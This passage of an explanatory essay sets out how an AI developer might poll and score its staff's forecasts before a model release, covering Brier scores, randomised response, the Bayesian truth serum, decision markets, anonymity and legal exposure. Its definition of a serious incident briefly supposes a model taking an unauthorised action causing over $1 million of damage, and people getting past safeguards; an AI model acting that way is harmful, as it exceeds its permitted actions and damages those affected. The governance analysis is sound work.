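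Employees also have less legal protection when they go to the press than when they make an official report, because California's law does not list journalists among the people to whom staff can report a danger. Those who talk to a reporter anyway may be very worried, or may just think they are unlikely to be caught.

Anthropic or OpenAI could give a number instead of "many" by asking everyone who has worked with an unreleased model whether it is safe to release. The company could publish the count and keep the reasons confidential, since the reasons would contain most of the sensitive detail.

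## Designing a poll and forecast before a release

A company that wanted a count instead of "many employees" would have to decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and what to do with the answers. The release described here and its staff, dates and results are invented.

### An invented release with 60 eligible staff

The company plans to release a model on 1 March. On 8 February an outside survey firm sends a form to the 60 people who know the model best: 14 who trained it, 18 evaluators and red-teamers, 12 who built its safeguards, 8 security engineers, and 8 employees who have used it heavily in their own work. The company gets the totals but never sees how any individual answered. The chief executive has promised to respond to the results in writing before the release. If the company wanted to open the model to all its staff in February, the firm would need to send the form earlier,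 because wide internal use may be riskier than the release.

| Question | What settles the answer | Can the company score it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance that every test on the attached list will be finished, on the version being released, by 1 March? | The test records | Yes, on 1 March |
| If the model ships on 1 March, what is the chance of a serious incident within 90 days? | An outside panel, using a written definition | Yes, by 30 May, but only if the model ships on 1 March |
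| Should this ship as planned? | Nothing | No |

A serious incident here means somebody gets past the safeguards and obtains expert-level help with a weapon, or the model takes an unauthorised action that does more than $1 million of damage. The panel can only count known incidents. A company with weak monitoring would notice fewer incidents, so its staff could score well by forecasting few.

Staff write their forecasts as percentages in a blank space, which avoids the broad "unlikely" answer choice that METR criticised in Anthropic's survey. The question about shipping has an option for people who can't judge.

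That question mixes a belief about the model with a view about how much risk is acceptable. An engineer who puts the chance of an incident at 2 per cent might say no because she thinks that is too high, while a colleague who puts it at 10 per cent might say yes because he expects the model to do a lot of good. Anyone who answers no therefore also says whether it would help to finish a test, add a safeguard, release to fewer people, or not release the model at all.

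### Why an honest forecast gets the best score

The company scores forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an evaluator believes that the risk of a serious incident is 30 per cent. If she says so, she expects a penalty of

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

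If she says 5 per cent to please her manager, she expects

0.3 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.27

Someone who believes *q* and states *r* expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − q) + (r − q)². Her answer doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if she states what she believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. It also discourages exaggeration, since someone who believes the probability is 30 per cent expects the same penalty for stating 55 per cent as for stating 5.

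But an honest forecast minimises her penalty only on average. She puts the chance of no incident at 70 per cent. If none happens, her penalty is 0.09, while a colleague who forecast a 5 per cent chance of an incident gets 0.0025. If the company praised the best forecaster after each release, staff would soon learn to give low numbers. The company should add up scores over many questions before it rewards anyone.

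The risk to a forecaster's career can easily outweigh her reward for accuracy. Suppose the company pays each forecaster $1,000, minus $1,000 times the squared error of her forecast. If she believes the probability is 30 per cent, saying so instead of saying 5 per cent earns her an extra $62.50 on average. But if her manager can see the forecast, and she thinks the higher figure adds a 1 per cent chance of losing a promotion worth $20,000, honesty also costs her an average of $200.

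If that career cost rises by $8 for each percentage point in her forecast, she does best by forecasting zero. To limit her understatement to five points, the company would have to raise the maximum prize to $8,000, or $480,000 for all 60 people. Hiding individual forecasts from managers is much cheaper. The survey firm can keep the names, calculate the scores and pay the prizes itself, but staff who don't trust the firm will still answer as if their managers could see their forecasts.

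### A coin toss to protect the doubters

No event will settle whether the model should have shipped, so the Brier score can't reward honest answers to that question. Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) describes a way to protect people who answer awkward questions. Each person privately spins a pointer that lands on one of two groups, and says only whether it landed on her own. The interviewer doesn't see where it landed, so a yes doesn't reveal her group.

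A version with coins is easier to explain. The company asks, "Do you have a serious doubt about shipping this model as planned?" Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it comes up heads. If it comes up tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads or no for tails, whatever she thinks.

Of the 60 staff, about 30 should answer truthfully, 15 should say yes because of the coin and 15 should say no because of it. If 24 people say yes, subtracting the expected 15 leaves 9 yes answers from the roughly 30 people who answered truthfully, so an estimated 30 per cent of staff have a serious doubt.

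The protection makes the estimate much less precise. Its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) / 0.5 ≈ 0.126

or nearly 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a direct poll in which 30 per cent say yes. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 55 per cent. These figures treat the 60 as a sample from a larger staff. If the company only wants to know about these 60 people and all of them answer honestly, a direct poll has no sampling error, but the coins still add an error of about 11 points.

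The coin version is statistically equivalent to a pointer that lands on one group 75 per cent of the time. Warner calculated that, when half the population belongs to the group in question, a survey using such a pointer needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers. A company with 60 eligible staff can't reach that number, since it can't recruit 340 more people who know the model.

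Randomised response is still better if enough people would lie in a direct poll. If 30 per cent of staff have doubts, its typical error is smaller once about four in ten doubters would hide their view in a direct poll. This assumes that everybody follows the coins, but an employee who supports the launch might refuse to say yes when the coins require it. If five of the 15 people required to say yes said no, the number of yes answers would fall to 19 and the estimate to 13 per cent.

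The coins also don't protect staff completely. If a manager somehow saw one person's yes, he could raise his estimate that she has doubts from 30 per cent to 56 per cent. That is well short of proof, but it may be enough for a suspicious manager. For a group this small, a direct poll that staff trust would be better. The coins are worth using where trust has broken down or in a poll of several hundred people.

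### When doubt is more common than staff expect

Another method asks people to predict their colleagues' answers. Drazen Prelec published it in 2004 as the Bayesian truth serum, and MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* describes projects that apply it to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts. Each person answers the question and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

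score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric one, and people earn separate points for predicting their colleagues accurately.

Suppose 35 per cent of staff say "not ready", but the average prediction was that 15 per cent would. Each person who said "not ready" scores ln(0.35/0.15), or about 0.85. If the average prediction for "ready" was 85 per cent, each person who said "ready" scores ln(0.65/0.85), or about −0.27.

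The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A doubter might guess that 25 per cent of colleagues agree with her, while someone without doubts guesses 10 per cent. She therefore expects "not ready" to be more common than the average prediction, so she expects an honest answer to score best. The reasoning fails if she thinks that only 5 per cent share her doubts but that colleagues will predict 15, because she would then expect a better score for saying "ready". Prelec's proof also assumes a very large group in which everyone else is honest. Later versions work for very small groups on yes-or-no questions, but depend heavily on people starting from similar assumptions.

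Experiments have tested the method, but under conditions very different from a launch decision. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) relied mainly on recognition questions, in which people say whether they have heard of something. People answering such questions have less to lose than an engineer who contradicts her manager about a product.

The gap between 35 and 15 per cent is useful even if the company pays nobody, because it measures pluralistic ignorance. Here, 21 people have doubts, when staff expected about nine.

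The gap may also be a clue about who is right. If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that it is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to get it wrong. More people therefore say no than the group predicted. The 21 doubters might likewise have seen test results that their colleagues haven't, or they might share a groundless worry that they rarely mention. The company should ask the doubters what they have seen before treating them as better informed. Ten people who agreed in advance to answer "not ready" and predict a low figure could also create much of the gap.

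### A warning that prevents its own test

If staff put the chance of a serious incident at 30 per cent, the company may delay the release. The forecast then can't be scored, and nobody finds out whether 30 per cent was right. Over the years, the company would mostly score forecasts that put the risk low enough for it to go ahead, and would learn little about how accurate its staff's warnings were.

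Paying for forecasts makes this worse. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied what happens when a decision-maker asks for forecasts about several options and always picks the one that looks best. Suppose a company will release its model on 1 March or, after more testing, on 1 April, whichever has the lower forecast risk of a serious incident. The current forecasts are 20 per cent for March and 15 per cent for April. The evaluator, who answers last, believes the true risks are 50 per cent for March and 10 per cent for April. The company will pay her for improving the forecast for the date it chooses.

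If she is honest, the company chooses April. She has moved the April forecast by only five points, so she expects to improve its Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. But if she falsely says 60 per cent for April while honestly saying 50 per cent for March, she steers the company into launching in March, even though she thinks that launch is as likely as not to end in a serious incident. She then expects to improve the March forecast's score by 0.3², or 0.09, which is 36 times as much.

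Few engineers would do that for a small prize, and most would be horrified by the idea. But the example shows that a scoring rule suited to outside events, such as elections, can reward dishonesty when the forecast affects the decision. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) looks for markets that avoid this. One solution is to leave part of the decision to chance. Every option must have some probability of being chosen (*Securities Based Decision Markets*, 2021).

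Suppose the company follows the forecasts 95 per cent of the time and does the opposite 5 per cent of the time. It divides each payment by the probability that it would choose the option it took, so a payment for the unlikely option is multiplied by 20. The evaluator then expects the same reward for improving either forecast, whichever date looks better, and gains nothing by lying.

The drawback is that the company would sometimes release a model on the date its staff considered more dangerous, and no chief executive could defend a serious incident by saying that a lottery had chosen the launch date. The company could make such releases rarer by lowering their probability, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that very small probabilities make the payments vary wildly and expose the company to large losses. At a probability of 1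 per cent, the payment would be 100 times larger.

*Proxy Forecasting* suggests a better approach, asking staff to forecast something the company will observe whatever it decides. For example, staff could forecast how many critical failures an outside red team will find in two weeks of testing the final version, starting on 1 March, whether or not the model has shipped. The company can score that forecast even if it delays the release. However, the red team might miss the kind of harm that worried the staff.

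The company could also reward forecasters for how well things turn out instead of for accuracy. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that forecasters then want the company to make the best choice, even if it decides partly at random. But that reward alone doesn't make them state exact probabilities. If the company delays whenever the forecast is above 20 per cent, forecasts of 30 and 90 per cent lead to the same delay and the same reward. The paper also constructs a score that rewards accuracy about the option the company takes as well. No such score can fully check a forecast about the option the company rejects.

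### Disasters too rare to score

Even when the company releases every model on time, it has little evidence for scoring forecasts of the worst outcomes, because they are rare. Suppose a red-teamer believes the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent but writes 0.1 per cent. Under the $1,000 scheme, understating the risk costs him 36 cents on average. If the true risk is 2 per cent per release, there is a two-thirds chance that 20 releases will pass without a catastrophe. His record would then look better than that of a colleague who honestly wrote 2 per cent every time.

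After a few dozen questions about more common events, such as severe jailbreaks, the company would know whose forecasts to take seriously. But someone who predicts jailbreaks well may still be poor at judging a kind of attack that nobody has tried.

Other methods work without anyone observing the outcome. *Collective Revelation* presents one that rewards truthful answers and gives more weight to better-informed experts. This could help get honest opinions about a catastrophe, but honest experts can all be wrong in the same way.

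### Small teams

Only four of the 18 evaluators in the invented company work on biology. If the company reports results by team and three of the four say "not ready", their manager can almost work out who they are. The survey firm should report only on groups of at least ten. It also has to stop people from working out a smaller group's results by subtraction. If it reports 21 doubters among all 60 staff and 18 among the 56 outside the biology team, anybody can tell that the biology team has three.

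Written reasons are the most useful part of the form, but they are also the easiest to trace to their writers. The firm could reword each one and let its writer approve the new version before the company sees it. Pooling the results hides how much each person knows, and three biologists' doubts about a biology test deserve more attention than three recruiters' doubts. The form can ask whether people have seen the relevant test results themselves, and the firm can then report how many of the 21 doubters had, without naming their teams.

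### Staff with shares

Owning company shares may also affect how staff answer, as it seems to have done slightly at Google, but it doesn't always push them towards a launch. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares. She expects a delay to cut their price by 2 per cent, which would cost her $40,000, and a serious incident to cut it by 20 per cent, which would cost her $400,000. A release with a 30 per cent risk of an incident would cost her $120,000 on average, so her shares give her a reason to report the risk honestly. She would expect to gain from a launch only if she thought the risk was below 10 per cent.

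That changes if she can sell soon after the launch, because what happens during most of the 90 days would then not affect the price she gets. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that, before going public, Anthropic was weighing how much stock shareholders could sell on the first day and how long lock-ups, the periods when they can't sell, should last. Staff may keep their shares even when they can sell. According to a news report reposted on Webull, investors lined up roughly $6 billion to buy shares at a $350 billion valuation, but current and former Anthropic employees declined to sell enough to meet the demand.

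*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that keep forecasts truthful even when experts have a stake in the decision. To use such a rule here, the developer would have to estimate what each employee stands to gain or lose, including hopes of promotion, which few people would want to tell their employer. It would be simpler to also poll some people who hold no shares, such as outside red-teamers, and compare their answers with those of the staff. Even perfectly aligned shareholders would ignore harm that doesn't affect the share price.

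### Leaks and lawsuits

The forecast about testing would be valuable to anyone betting on the release date. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a public prediction market, had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Kubinec, in *Prediction markets*, doubted that an insider would risk such a valuable job for a few thousand dollars. But Intelligize reports that in May 2026 US authorities charged a Google software engineer with fraud over bets that allegedly relied on confidential company data. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, describes companies scrambling to stop this kind of betting.

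The company could limit the early results to the decision-makers and show staff the totals after the decision, but staff would then learn too late how many of them had doubts. Instead, the company could share the answers about shipping immediately and withhold only the forecast about dates, which a gambler would want most.

Lawyers may have a stronger objection. If the company releases the model on 1 March, it causes serious harm in April, and the victims sue, a court may order the company to hand over a document showing that 21 of 60 experts thought the model wasn't ready. A cautious lawyer might advise the company never to run the poll. Running it through the legal department might keep some of it confidential, but a company shouldn't count on that for a poll it uses to make ordinary business decisions.

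The best reply is that the same file would contain the chief executive's written response. If that response shows that the company looked into the doubts, repeated a test and had good reasons to go ahead, it could help the company's defence. The file would hurt a company that ignored the doubts, which gives executives a reason to take the result seriously. The survey firm can also promise in advance to delete names once it has paid the prizes, unless the law requires it to keep them. Randomised response helps here because a court can demand the answers, but nobody has a record of the coin tosses.

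### What AI developers have disclosed

No AI developer appears to have published its staff's forecasts of a model's release date, the completion of its tests or the chance of a serious incident alongside the outcomes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) came closest to requiring such forecasts in writing. When Anthropic tested a model thoroughly, it had to make "informal forecasts" of how likely further training and better techniques were to improve the results before the next round of tests.

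Anthropic had introduced these estimates in October 2024. They partly replaced a fixed safety margin, because the company thought the science of testing was too immature to determine exactly how large the margin should be. The policy didn't specify who should make the forecasts or require anyone to score them. Anthropic hoped to improve them until it could rely on them for judgements about risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) doesn't include such estimates in its list of what a risk report must contain, although it does require plans for monitoring risks over time.

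Some developers also run internal markets but say little about them. Kubinec, citing The Information, writes that Google and Anthropic have built markets in which staff bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project, but he gives no prices or results. Google has disclosed how many people use its market, but Astral Codex Ten reports that most of the content is secret because it concerns the company's plans. Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone who decides on releases looks at its market's prices.
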